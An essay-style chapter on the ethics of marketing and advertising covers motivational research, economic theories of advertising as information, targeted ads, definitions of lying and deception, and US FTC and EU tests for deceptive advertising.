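# The ethics of persuasion in marketing: information, deception and manipulation

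## Marketing, advertising and the ways of influencing a buyer

Marketing is everything a seller does to find, attract and keep buyers. Textbooks divide it into four Ps: product, price, place (the shops, websites and wholesalers through which goods reach the buyer) and promotion. Advertising is one kind of promotion, in which a company, charity or political party pays to show people a message promoting a product, service or cause. The word comes from the Latin for "to turn toward", and *Advertising Ethics*, in the Encyclopedia of Business and Professional Ethics, uses that root to explain that advertisers want potential customers to turn toward a product, service or idea.

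Marketers have a more flattering definition of their field. The American Marketing Association's *What Is Marketing?* describes it as the work of making, publicising and supplying things that are valuable to buyers, to business partners and to "society at large". The association added society to the definition in January 2008. The earlier wording, quoted in MediaPost's *AMA Broadens Definition Of 'Marketing'* (2008), mentioned only value to customers and benefits to the organisation and its stakeholders. The current wording, read literally, implies that a firm selling a useless tonic with a false promise is not marketing, since the tonic has value only for the firm. An ethical assessment needs the neutral sense, which covers marketing whether or not it serves the buyer.

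Philosophers have written far more about advertising than about the rest of marketing. In a 2008 book discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Marketing Ethics*, the philosopher George Brenkert suggests that promotion attracts the most criticism because it is the part of marketing that outsiders see. Another reason is probably that advertising works on a buyer's beliefs and desires, which are old subjects in philosophy, while price and distribution change what the buyer can choose from. Business ethicists have said relatively little about sales, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* notes, although a salesperson is in a sense the last advertiser a customer meets.

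In *Advertising and Behavior Control*, Arrington (1982) asks what advertising does to the buyer: "Is advertising information, or creation of desire?"

Defenders of marketing answer that it connects people with things that serve them. *Business Week* wrote in the 1950s that it could find nothing very sinister in a science that teaches sellers to get along with people "by giving them what they want". In Arrington's account of the reasoning, a business that offered unwanted goods would soon close, and customers who keep buying the same product must want it. Some philosophers add an argument from autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by one's own beliefs, desires and values. People already want healthy food or a safe car, and they are more likely to get it if sellers tell them what is available.

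Critics answer that marketing manufactures wants for profit. According to *Selling Illusions*, a critical study of advertising and propaganda, advertising mainly serves to arouse desires, many of them without a rational basis, and the information it gives is secondary and usually partial. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith spoke of "the manipulation of consumer desire". Other critics object to the economic system itself. The Concise Encyclopedia of Business Ethics' *Ethics in Advertising* (2023) reports their charge that capitalism needs advertising to create "needs" people did not formerly have, which harms the health of society.

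The two camps agree on the sales figures. A customer's tenth purchase of the same cola shows that the customer wants cola, but not where that want came from or whether the customer is better off for having that want.

A middle answer is that marketing both informs and manipulates, and that the ethical task is to tell the cases apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on business ethics, most advertising has an informational component and a persuasive component, and each can be assessed ethically. Some advertisements inform and others manipulate, but a single advertisement can also mix the two. For example, a truck maker can give the true towing weight over pictures of rugged men on a mountain road. This middle answer is the most plausible one, but it is also the least complete, because it still has to explain which parts of such an advertisement inform and which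 manipulate.

### The quarrel over motivational research

The modern dispute began in the United States in the 1940s and 1950s with motivational research, the use of psychoanalysis and the social sciences to find out why people buy. Manufacturers' market researchers had been asking questions such as how many married women in Omaha would buy a three-legged stove at a certain price, and the answers predicted sales badly. *The Hidden Persuaders* (Packard, 1957) collected such failures. When one brewery asked its customers whether they drank its light beer or its regular, they said light by better than three to one, though it was brewing nine times as much regular. In another survey, interviewers took every name from a loan company's records, and every person denied borrowing from personal-loan companies. Meanwhile, competing brands were growing more alike. The advertising man David Ogilvy argued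 that the more similar two products are, the smaller the part reason plays in choosing between them.

Agencies hired psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists. These researchers relied on tests from clinical psychology and on "depth interviews", which probed for motives that customers could not or would not state. In late 1954, the trade journal *Printer's Ink* asked its panel of marketers about such methods. Of the 64 who replied, 32 had used them; 27 reported using depth interviews and only one the Rorschach inkblot test.

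Ernest Dichter became the best-known practitioner. He grew up in a poor Jewish household in Vienna, earned a doctorate in psychology, and arrived in New York in September 1938 with his wife and $100 (Horowitz, *The Birth of a Salesman*). He worked for an advertising agency and for the broadcaster CBS before setting up his own firm (Malherek, *Ernest Dichter and American Market Research, 1946-77*). He advised shoe sellers to sell women "lovely feet" rather than shoes. By 1941 he was already telling agencies that a successful agency "manipulates human motivations and desires" and develops a need for goods that the public may not have wanted before.

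Critics have quoted that sentence ever since as a confession, though Dichter did not mean it as one. In Horowitz's account, he saw consumer goods as symbols of personal growth and creative self-expression, and in 1956 he urged advertisers in his newsletter to show people that enjoying their prosperity was moral. He accepted much of what the critics later said about the method but denied that it was bad to use it on people.

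Vance Packard, a magazine journalist, brought the matter to the general public. *The Hidden Persuaders* appeared in April 1957, reached the top of the *New York Times* list that August, and had three million copies in print by 1975. Packard argued that persuaders were using psychiatry and social science to channel people's habits and purchases, typically "beneath our level of awareness". He reported that two thirds of the hundred largest American advertisers had geared campaigns to this approach. The book's later fame as an exposé of subliminal advertising is largely a mistake. Packard held a version of the middle answer, since he also conceded, as his admirers tend to forget, that a numerical majority of advertising people, fund raisers and politicians "still do a straightforward job" and treat the public as rational citizens.

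The evidence that the techniques Packard described worked came largely from the people selling them, such as Dichter, who charged $500 a day. Packard reported the estimate of Wallace Wulfeck, a psychologist who chaired an industry committee on the subject, that motivational research was about as advanced as opinion polling had been in the early 1930s. In 1958 a reviewer for The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, saw no cause for real alarm, because people have always tried to influence one another and ridicule is a good defence. But an ancient practice can still take forms that nobody should accept, and ridicule doesn't protect people from influence they fail to notice, which was the kind Packard complained about.

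The book is weaker in its use of the word "manipulate". Packard applies it to practices as different as package design, election campaigns, personality tests for executives and a Florida housing development that supplied new residents with friends.

### From giving reasons to making threats

Ways of influencing a buyer range from rational persuasion to coercion. Rational persuasion means influencing someone by offering reasons one believes are good. For example, a shop assistant shows a customer that a new refrigerator will use half the electricity of the old one, and lets the customer work out the savings. A "security firm" uses coercion when it threatens to burn down a shop unless the shopkeeper buys its services. The shopkeeper technically still has a choice, but no reasonable person would refuse.

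Most commercial influence falls between rational persuasion and coercion. A non-rational appeal moves people through feeling or association without giving them a reason to buy, as when a truck maker surrounds its trucks with images of manliness. Deception causes a false belief. In the 1980s, Beech-Nut sold a drink that contained no juice as "100% apple juice". The company paid a $2 million fine, and two of its executives went to prison. Pressure makes refusal unpleasant without taking the choice away, as when a kitchen salesman sits on a couple's sofa for three hours and will not leave until they sign.

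The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg arranged such techniques on a single "spectrum of force". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the spectrum ran from compulsion to simple requests, and the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act fell somewhere around manipulation and persuasion. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a case from that part of the spectrum. A doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced and could refuse without great difficulty, but takes the drug because refusing this doctor is awkward. A shopper may buy a jacket for the same reason after an assistant has spent an hour fetching sizes.

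A single scale of pressure has no good place for deception, though, because a relaxed and friendly liar applies no pressure at all. The encyclopedia therefore considers a space with two dimensions, an idea it finds in Sapir Handelman's work. One dimension runs from rational persuasion to coercion, and the other runs from rational persuasion to outright lying. The honest salesman on the sofa and the charming fraud are both far from rational persuasion, but the salesman is closer to coercion and the fraud is closer to lying.

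"Manipulation" is the usual name for objectionable influence in this middle ground, but theorists disagree over whether trickery, pressure or bypassing reason defines it. Non-rational appeals are the hardest cases for them. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new, yet they are not obviously manipulative. People do not object when a job applicant wears a good suit, even though it is poor evidence of how the applicant will look or work on an ordinary day. A seller who makes only true statements may still be manipulating buyers, because the seller chooses which truths they hear.

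### Four test advertisements

Arguments about advertising in general tend to go wrong because each side has a different advertisement in mind. Four invented advertisements will therefore serve as fixed examples for comparison.

- (A) A supermarket hangs a notice over the apples with their true price.
- (B) A cola company shows a film of young people dancing, swimming and laughing with bottles in their hands. Nobody mentions taste, ingredients or cost.
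- (C) A shopping site prints "only 2 left" beside a pair of shoes. In the true version the warehouse holds two pairs; in the false version it holds hundreds.
- (D) A charity asks for donations under a photograph of a suffering child. The photograph is genuine and the money helps such children.

The price notice is as close to pure information as advertising gets, but even here the supermarket has chosen to direct shoppers' attention to price. The cola film is an example of what ethicists call associative advertising, in which a company links its product to a feeling or ideal that has little to do with the product.

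The low-stock message on the shopping page is a useful example because its wording and likely effect on the shopper are the same whether or not it is true. If stock is low, the site gives the shopper a reason to hurry, though the shopper may also feel pressured. If stock is not low, the site both deceives and pressures the shopper.

Like the cola company, the charity uses a picture to stir a feeling, but for a cause most people admire. Anyone who condemns the cola film only because it works on emotion has to condemn the charity's appeal too, or find a difference between them. One possible difference is that the child's suffering is itself a reason to give, whereas other people's youth is no reason to drink cola. Another is that nobody profits from the charity's appeal. Packard did not think a good cause settled the matter, and he asked about the morality of fund raisers who play on donors'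 secret desires for self-enhancement.

### Identifying manipulation and judging it

That question comes from a list in Packard's last chapter, where nearly every item begins "What is the morality of". He asks whether a practice is right and mostly assumes it is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on manipulation separates two questions. The *identification question* is which forms of influence are manipulative. The *evaluation question* is when manipulation is wrong, and why.

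How we define manipulation limits what we can say about whether it is wrong, and vice versa. Suppose someone defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and adds that it is wrong whatever the consequences. Then the cola film, the charity's photograph and the applicant's good suit are all wrong, and sellers, fundraisers and job seekers may use only argument. Few people would accept this, so we need either a narrower definition or a less strict moral judgment. Making wrongness part of the definition, as "murder" means wrongful killing, does not help. The philosopher Allen Wood objects that moral argument should point to facts about a situation that give us reason to condemn it, and a word that already contains the condemnation cannot do that.

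Manipulation may sometimes be justified. In the encyclopedia's example, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and hardly anyone thinks the interrogator should have held back. One explanation is that manipulation is always a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong to some extent, but the lives at stake outweigh it. Another is that manipulation is only presumptively wrong, and in this case the presumption fails, so there is no wrong to outweigh. If manipulation is always wrong to some extent, an interrogator who could get the same answer by honest means ought to prefer them, but if it is only presumptively wrong, there may be no such reason.

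Judging the false "only 2 left" claim doesn't require most of this analysis, because the seller lies to get a sale, and that is wrong whether or not it is also manipulation. The charity's photograph does require it, because whether the photograph is manipulative can affect whether the charity should keep using it. Two trustees might both approve it for different reasons. One thinks pity is a fitting response to a suffering child, so the appeal is not manipulative. The other thinks it is manipulative but approves because the money saves lives. They will vote the same way until somebody shows them that a plain appeal, without the photograph, raises just as much. Then only the second trustee's view of the photograph gives a reason to take it down.

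## Advertising as information that matches buyers with products

Someone with a leaking roof needs a roofer, and the roofer needs customers. If they never hear of each other, both lose out. Defenders of marketing consider this situation typical. In their view, an advertisement does much the same job as a neighbour who knows a good roofer, except that the roofer pays for the advertisement.

The marketing profession describes its work as starting with the customer rather than the product. In *Consumerism is the "shame of marketing"* (2017), a reprinted passage from his work on management, the management writer Peter Drucker calls selling and marketing "antithetical". He argues that marketers should understand the customer so well that the product "fits her and sells itself", which would make selling superfluous. Philip Kotler writes in *Marketing* that Drucker very much wanted people to stop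 confusing the new discipline with selling, but that companies and the public have yet to learn the distinction.

Under Drucker's ideal, a product sells itself and its maker has to do little more than announce it. By this standard, a company that spends heavily on persuasion has probably failed at marketing. Drucker conceded that business might be a long way from the ideal, and he took consumerism, the organised complaints of buyers, as proof. In the American Marketing Association's definition, marketing research connects the public to the marketer "through information". In September 2026 a working group of the association was asking marketers whether to revise the definition of marketing, and what marketing "should ultimately be accountable for".

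### The cost of looking for a seller

Economists have a more exact version of the matching argument, which doesn't depend on marketers' good intentions. It begins with buyers not knowing who sells what at which price. *The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) gives the example of 27 Chicago car dealers who, in February 1959, quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet after an average amount of haggling. A buyer who wanted the lowest price had to spend time going from dealer to dealer, which Stigler called "search".

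Suppose half the shops in a town charge $2 for an item and half charge $3. A buyer who tries one shop pays $2.50 on average. A buyer who tries two and takes the lower price pays $2.25 on average, because only one buyer in four finds the $3 price at both. With three shops the average falls to $2.125, and with four to $2.0625. Each additional shop saves half as much as the one before, so it makes sense to stop when trying another would cost more than it is likely to save. If trying a shop takes ten cents' worth of time, a buyer who wants one unit should try three shops, and one who wants ten units should try six.

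Advertising makes these enquiries much cheaper. Stigler gives the example of someone looking in person for a buyer for a used car. Fewer than one in a hundred randomly chosen families will be looking to buy even a popular model within the next month. A $5 newspaper advertisement reaches perhaps 25,000 readers, or fifty for a penny. When many sellers advertise their prices, the differences between them shrink sharply, because expensive shops can no longer rely on customers who don't know of other shops. Some differences remain because no combination of newspapers and other media reaches every buyer in time.

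In *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (1972), the economist Lee Benham tested whether advertising affects prices. Some American states banned advertising for eyeglasses and others allowed it, so Benham compared what people had paid in each, using a survey of purchases in 1963. Buyers paid about $33 on average in states with full bans and about $26 in states without restrictions, a difference of roughly 25 per cent. The gap was widest between North Carolina, which had strict rules and where buyers paid about $37, and Texas and the District of Columbia, where they paid about $18.

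This is good evidence against the common complaint that advertising must raise prices because buyers pay for it. But states differ in more than their advertising laws, and a state that protected its opticians from advertising may also have protected them from competition in other ways. Average prices also don't show whether the cheaper glasses were as good.

Stigler set quality aside by assuming that all sellers offer the same article. He thought his remarks applied best to classified advertisements, and wrote that he was not equipped to discuss advertising in general. His analysis fits a supermarket's price sign over the apples reasonably well, particularly if the supermarket also prints the price in a newspaper and saves people a trip. It doesn't cover a shopper who can see the price of two tins of tuna and wants to know which tastes better.

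### What buyers can infer from heavy advertising

In *Advertising as Information* (1974), the economist Phillip Nelson divides the qualities of a product into two kinds. Buyers can check *search qualities*, such as the style of a dress, before they pay, but they discover *experience qualities*, such as the taste of canned tuna, only afterwards.

Lying about a search quality, one that buyers can check before they buy, is seldom profitable. If a dress looks nothing like its picture, the customer will see this at the shop and leave. Nelson recognizes that sellers have some incentive to exaggerate, because a customer who has already made the trip may settle for a slightly worse dress. But a seller who exaggerates also loses credibility and wastes time on people who don't buy.

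Buyers have less power with experience qualities, where their main sanction is not buying again. Nelson thinks this is enough to keep sellers honest about what a product is for, but not about how well it works. The makers of Pepto-Bismol have no reason to call it a stomach remedy if it isn't one, since they could just as well make something that is. But they would call it the most soothing remedy on the market even if it were the least soothing, so a sensible buyer learns nothing from the claim. As some support for the distinction, Nelson notes that the US Federal Trade Commission found 58 advertisements deceptive about product quality in the first half of 1965, all concerning experience qualities.

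The buyer can still learn something from the fact that the brand advertises at all. Nelson calls this indirect information: what a buyer can infer from heavy advertising, whatever the advertisement says. The inference depends on repeat sales. A seller pays for advertising once to win a customer, and then earns a margin every time that customer buys. If *A* is the cost of winning the customer, *m* the margin on each sale and *n* the number of purchases, then

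profit per customer = *m* × *n* − *A*.

Suppose two brands of tuna each spend 100 on advertising to win a customer and earn 40 per sale. People who try the good brand like it and buy it five times, while those who try the bad brand buy it once.

| Product | Margin per sale | Purchases | Total earned | Advertising cost | Profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good brand | 40 | 5 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
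| Bad brand | 40 | 1 | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| Bad brand, high margin | 150 | 1 | 150 | 100 | 50 |

If two brands earn the same margin on each sale, only the good one can afford to advertise. A shopper who sees a brand advertised everywhere can therefore conclude that other people have been buying it again, even if the advertisement doesn't describe the product and the seller doesn't intend to inform anyone.

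In the third row, the inference fails because the bad brand earns 150 on a single sale. It makes a profit of 50 on every disappointed customer, so it keeps looking for new ones. Both brands now advertise, and the shopper can no longer use advertising to tell them apart. For the signal to work, *A* must be more than the bad product earns from a customer and less than the good product earns. This condition is likely to fail for products with cheap ingredients and a high price, and for things people buy only once or twice in their lives. It also fails when advertising is cheap. At a cost of 30 per customer, even the original bad brand makes a profit of 10.

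Nelson addresses this problem in an appendix, where he considers equally efficient firms that can choose between a poor product with a high margin and a good product with a low one. In equilibrium both choices must earn the same from an uninformed buyer, which in the example would mean a margin of 200 for the bad brand. If advertising only brought in first-time buyers, Nelson concludes, the two firms would have equal reason to advertise. He argues that advertising can still signal quality because it also helps people remember a brand's name, and a seller gains more from being remembered if customers want to come back. This argument is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that sellers of bad products cannot afford to advertise.

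Nelson has other reasons for expecting advertised brands to be better buys. A firm that can produce more of what people want for each dollar of cost will usually want to expand, so it will lower its price and advertise more. Advertisers also choose media whose audiences are likely to buy again. He observes that an expensive, esoteric soup appears in the *New Yorker* while Campbell's appears in *Good Housekeeping*, so readers tend to see the soup that suits them.

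His evidence is suggestive at best. In three issues of *Life* magazine from March 1972, he found six brands that claimed to be the largest of their kind and none that advertised a lower rank. He takes this as a sign that the bigger seller is usually the better buy, but companies would advertise being the largest whenever buyers believed that bigger sellers were better, whether or not they were. His figures on media are stronger evidence. He predicted that sellers of experience goods would favour television, where viewers have little else to do during a commercial, and that sellers of search goods would favour magazines, which people can study. In 1966, advertisers of experience goods such as food and toiletries spent about 2.45 times as much on network television as on magazines, while the ratio for search goods such as clothing and furniture was 1.16. This supports the distinction between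 the two kinds of goods, but it doesn't show that heavily advertised brands were any better than their rivals.

### A good purchase for a silly reason

Nelson argues that buyers don't need to follow this reasoning. Suppose a man buys the advertised tuna because he believes a film star eats it. His reason is silly, but the brand could afford the film star because people keep buying the tuna, so he ends up with the better tin. Nelson calls such buyers victims of "the most benign form of deception", because it leads them to do what they should have done anyway. He adds that if trusting advertisements regularly led to bad purchases, people would have noticed over the generations and stopped.

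Arrington extends the argument to feelings. Somebody who wants to feel well dressed sees Izod's alligator shirts advertised in every magazine. The campaign would not have lasted if earlier buyers had been disappointed, so its survival is some evidence that the shirt gives people that feeling. This seems right about fashion, because being in fashion largely means wearing a shirt that other people also buy.

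The philosopher Roger Crisp rejects the whole argument as "seriously mistaken" in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987; reprinted in Vaidya, *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*). He disputes the assumption that people judge a product on its merits once they have tried it. Persuasive advertising, as he uses the term, works by something other than facts and reasons, such as a link between a cosmetic and a buyer's unconscious wish for adventure. Buyers who never chose the product for its merits will not be disappointed when it lacks them. They will keep buying as long as the advertising continues, so their repeat purchases are no evidence of quality. Crisp even suspects the opposite, since a seller whose product had real merits could simply mention them.

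In the example, Crisp's bad brand sells five times at a margin of 40, just like the good one. But he overlooks that if these buyers return only because the advertising continues, the seller has to keep paying for it. With a reminder at 20 before each of the four later purchases, the bad brand earns 200, spends 180 on advertising and keeps 20. With reminders at 30 it loses money, while the good brand, whose customers come back unprompted, still makes 100. So Crisp shows that the signal can fail even when margins are equal, provided that reminders are cheap and the persuasion is strong enough to bring buyers back after a disappointing product. That is hard to believe for tuna, but easier for perfume or vitamin pills, which most people have no good way of judging.

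Crisp also argues that buyers lose autonomy when they buy for a silly reason, and that people would not hand over their decisions even to someone who decided better. This objection would hold even if every advertised product were excellent.

Nelson says that he has not analysed how advertising might change people's tastes "because I do not know how". Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, complains that economists in general take preferences as given, although sellers spend money on changing them. In his simplest model, two parties trade two goods, and one uses up part of its stock to make the other want its product more. The price then moves in the advertiser's favour. In the case Steedman draws, the advertiser ends up consuming more of both goods and the buyer less of both, so the buyer is worse off by both the old tastes and the new ones. The model is very simple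 and assumes that the advertising only shifts tastes and never tells the buyer anything useful, but it shows how the customer who buys a tenth cola could be worse off for wanting it.

### The quality of targeted offers

Online advertising ought to be the best case for the matching view. A shop on Facebook or Instagram can reach people who looked at soup pans yesterday, whereas Nelson's soup maker could only guess who read the *New Yorker*.

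In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (2025), Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, measured what this matching is worth to sellers. They used an experiment covering more than 70,000 advertisers on Meta's platforms to estimate how well campaigns worked with and without records of what people did on other websites and apps. Without those records, the median advertiser's cost of winning one additional customer would rise from about $38 to about $50. Small advertisers would lose the most, which makes sense if they sell niche products, such as left-handed guitars, and cannot afford to advertise to everyone.

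Targeting clearly benefits sellers, but the results for buyers are less good. *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (2023), by Eduardo Schnadower Mustri, Idris Adjerid and Alessandro Acquisti, reports a study in which nearly 500 participants compared products from advertisements targeted at them with competing products from ordinary search results and with randomly chosen products. The targeted products were more relevant to participants than the random ones, so the matching worked to that extent. But they cost about 10 per cent more than the products from search results, and were more than twice as likely to come from vendors with poor ratings from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about businesses.

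Search is a demanding comparison because some of these people would never have looked for the product, and the advertisement may have been their only way to hear of it. Even so, the result weakens the case for treating an advertisement as a sign of a good buy. Nelson's own reasoning may explain part of the result. In the tuna example, a product that people buy only once, at a margin of 40, loses money if winning a customer costs 50 and makes a little if it costs 38. By lowering that cost, better targeting can bring in sellers who previously could not have survived on disappointed customers. A person who sees a targeted advertisement also doesn't know how many others have seen it, whereas everybody could tell that a brand on network television was spending heavily.

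### Advertisements with almost no facts

Many advertisements give the buyer hardly anything to check, and Arrington collects some real examples. A perfume called Musk by English Leather was advertised as "The Civilized Way to Roar". The New York Life Insurance Company published a Christmas prayer for peace, harmony and confidence in the future, without mentioning insurance policies.

Kirkpatrick (1986), in *A Philosophic Defense of Advertising*, replies that all advertising both informs and persuades. A sign reading "lemonade—5¢" is pure information until a thirsty person walks past, and then it is very persuasive. A photograph of a product, even without text, informs people that the product exists, or still exists. The lemonade example is a good one because it shows that facts can move people as strongly as images do. The photograph is a weaker example because it informs only people who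 don't already know about the product, and viewers of the cola film of dancing swimmers have known about cola since childhood.

Stigler suggests that people find information tedious and may willingly pay more for it in an entertaining form. This would explain a comedian who reads out prices between jokes, but not the cola film, which contains no prices.

Nelson's theory deals better with such films, because on his account the expense of an advertisement signals quality and the content hardly matters. But then the cola company should not care what it films. It could simply announce its advertising budget, which would convey the relevant fact directly and cost less to film. Nelson noticed a version of this difficulty himself. If heavy advertising is a sign of quality, the firms that advertise most should boast about it, and they don't, apart from the occasional "As Advertised in *Life*". He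 argues that critics have given advertising such a bad name that the boast would not work. That might explain why companies keep quiet about their budgets, but not why they pay researchers to find out whether the people in the film should be dancing or swimming. Arrington reports a simpler answer from Theodore Levitt of the Harvard Business School, who held that buyers of cosmetics want hope and adventure as well as the powder.

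## Deception: false claims, misleading impressions and things left out

Advertising can match buyers with products only if it leaves buyers with true beliefs. A seller who never lies can still mislead them, because people can form a false belief from a true sentence.

### Lying, deceiving and misleading

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement you believe is false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A company can lie in this way to a general audience through a magazine advertisement or a television commercial. A statement can meet this definition even if it is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing he is somewhere else. The prisoner has lied, even though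 the comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

The philosopher Thomas Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. He also thinks people can lie without trying to deceive. *Lying and Deception*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on his book about the subject, quotes his example of a witness who denies having seen a murder because he fears the defendant will kill him. The witness wants to stay alive and may not care whether the jury believes him.

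"Misleading" is the broadest of these words. An advertisement is misleading if it gives people a false belief, or is likely to, even if nobody intended that.

A statement can be true and still deceive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call this paltering. Most don't count it as lying, because Mary believes what she says.

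A seller can mislead buyers with a label without lying. In the 1950s a company sold a sweater under the name "Cashmora". After the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, filed a complaint, the company added "No cashmere" in smaller print. *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising* (Preston and Richards, 1986) reports a survey of people who looked at a sweater with the new label. When asked what they thought of it, 12 per cent volunteered that it contained cashmere, and 22 per cent named cashmere when asked about the material. The label contained no false statement, because "Cashmora" was an invented name that stated nothing and "No cashmere" was true.

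### Whether deception requires intent

Suppose a company advertises a paint as "ready in an hour", meaning that it will be dry to the touch, but some buyers think they can sit on a freshly painted chair after an hour. If this misreading never occurred to anyone at the company, then on Carson's definition the company has misled these buyers but has not deceived them.

Attas (1999), in *What's wrong with "deceptive" advertising?*, starts from the legal notion of deceptive advertising, which depends on how reasonable people would understand an advertisement. Attas treats this as a moral question about where the advertiser's responsibility ends and the consumer's begins, rather than a factual one settled by counting how many people get the wrong idea. An advertisement is misleading if the advertiser is responsible for the false belief, whereas if the consumer is responsible, the consumer has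 miscomprehended it. The paint company may therefore be responsible for the ruined trousers even though it meant no harm.

Suppose the complaints now arrive, and the company keeps the slogan because it sells paint. It is unclear whether the company intends the false belief, since it might prefer that everyone understood the slogan correctly. In a 1934 case about lumber, the US Supreme Court held that a seller can commit a kind of fraud by "clinging to a benefit which is the product of misrepresentation", even if the seller made the misrepresentation innocently.

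Each view seems right about a different decision. Intent matters a great deal to whether the people at the paint company deserve blame or punishment, but much less to whether they should change the slogan, since the trousers are ruined whether or not anyone meant to mislead customers. An intent requirement would also be hard to apply to a large company, where one person writes the slogan, another approves it and a third reads the complaints.

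### The American test

In a policy statement to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) said it considers an advertisement or sales practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. The point at issue must also be material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC has to find only that a claim is likely to mislead, not that anyone believed it. It judges the overall impression an advertisement makes, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. The makers of Listerine mouthwash admitted in their advertisements that it could not absolutely prevent colds but still promised fewer colds, and the FTC held that the admission did not correct the false message. Telling customers the truth before they pay may not be enough either. The FTC has acted against encyclopedia sellers who misrepresented the purpose of their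 first visit, even though the people they visited learned the real purpose before buying anything.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its effect on consumers acting reasonably, so an advertiser is not liable for every misunderstanding. In a 1963 case about a swimming aid advertised as "invisible", the FTC observed that bakers may sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark. The standard depends on the audience. The FTC judges a cure marketed to terminally ill people by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, who may be especially ready to believe it, and a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. It also presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it, so a seller who sets out to deceive gullible people cannot easily argue in defense that only they believed the claim.

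The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. In a 1965 case about a remedy for tiredness, it held that buyers needed to know that the product helped only the small minority whose tiredness came from a lack of iron. In the notes to its statement, the FTC also explains that it takes buyers' preferences as given. If people want a hand-thrown mug, a seller may not pass off a machine-made one as hand-thrown, even if nobody could tell them apart.

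The FTC is slower to act when a product is cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because its seller depends on repeat purchases. This policy applies Nelson's argument about experience goods and has the same limits.

### The European average consumer

The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) covers unfair commercial practices. Under it, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its presentation would probably give the average consumer a false belief, even if every stated fact is true. The practice must also be likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities can stop such a practice without proving loss, intention or negligence.

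The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". National courts have to judge how this consumer would typically react, taking account of social, cultural and linguistic factors, rather than rely on a statistical average. If a seller aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the courts consider the average member of that group. They do the same if a practice is likely to distort only the choices of a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, provided the seller could reasonably have foreseen that effect.

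Critics say the "average consumer" of EU law is more careful than real ones. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, discuss a recent attempt to change this standard. An Italian bank offered people insurance as they signed for a loan, partly for risks unrelated to the loan. They were free to refuse the insurance, but the Italian competition authority argued that many saw it and the loan as one inseparable offer, and fined the bank €4.7 million. An Italian court then asked whether the average consumer should reflect what psychologists know about biased decisions. In November 2024 the EU's Court of Justice answered that the average consumer can have biases, but that a practice is unfair only if it is shown to have materially distorted the consumer's behaviour in the specific situation. Hinrichs and De Hert call this a very cautious adaptation, and think the threshold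 for such cases is rather high.

The supermarket's notice over the apples passes both tests, as long as shoppers read it correctly. Even if every word were true, the notice could mislead them if it hung between two kinds of apple and gave the price of the cheaper kind, or if the price applied only to members of a loyalty scheme.

The false "only 2 left" beside the shoes is also deceptive under both tests. The FTC presumes that express claims like this one are material, and the European directive lists availability among the characteristics sellers may not mislead buyers about. The case is harder if the site has two pairs in stock and another two hundred arriving on Thursday. "Only 2 left" is then literally true, but many shoppers will conclude that they must buy today or go without. On Carson's definition, the site deceives them if it chose the words to make them believe this. The FTC could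 object even if a programmer had just linked the message to the stock count, because shoppers would form the same false belief.

### When 15 per cent misunderstand

Suppose a tyre company uses a slogan to mean that it inspects every tyre before sale, which is true. 85% of viewers understand this, but the other 15% think the slogan means that the tyres are safe at any load and any air pressure, which is false. If a million people see the advertisement, 150,000 will have a dangerous belief about their tyres.

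On Carson's definition, whether the company deceived anyone depends on how it hoped viewers would read the slogan, not on the percentages. If it hoped that some would take the dangerous reading, it deceived them. Otherwise, it only misled them.

The FTC requires only that a practice mislead "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", a standard that a federal appeals court restated in the *POM Wonderful* appeal of 2015. The FTC's 1983 policy statement gives no percentage, but Preston and Richards describe a real case with these proportions. In 1972 the FTC prosecuted the tyre maker Firestone over advertisements that, among other things, implied its tyres were safe under all conditions of use. Firestone produced a survey in which 85 per cent of people had not taken the advertisements to make the claims the FTC alleged. The appeals court upheld the FTC, reasoning that an advertisement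 that misled 15 per cent of the public, or even 10 per cent, was hard to excuse. The FTC had earlier relied on 9 per cent in a case about an arthritis remedy and 14 per cent in one about watch prices. Two commissioners who dissented from the 1983 statement thought that 20 or 25 per cent was generally enough, and that a smaller share could suffice where people might be injured or lose a lot of money. So the tyre slogan is probably deceptive in American law, unless the dangerous reading is unreasonable.

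Under the European rule, the slogan is probably lawful. If 85 per cent of viewers understand it, a court is likely to find that the typical consumer does too, although the court need not follow the survey. The result could change if the other 15 per cent were mostly, say, elderly drivers, and the company could have foreseen their mistake.

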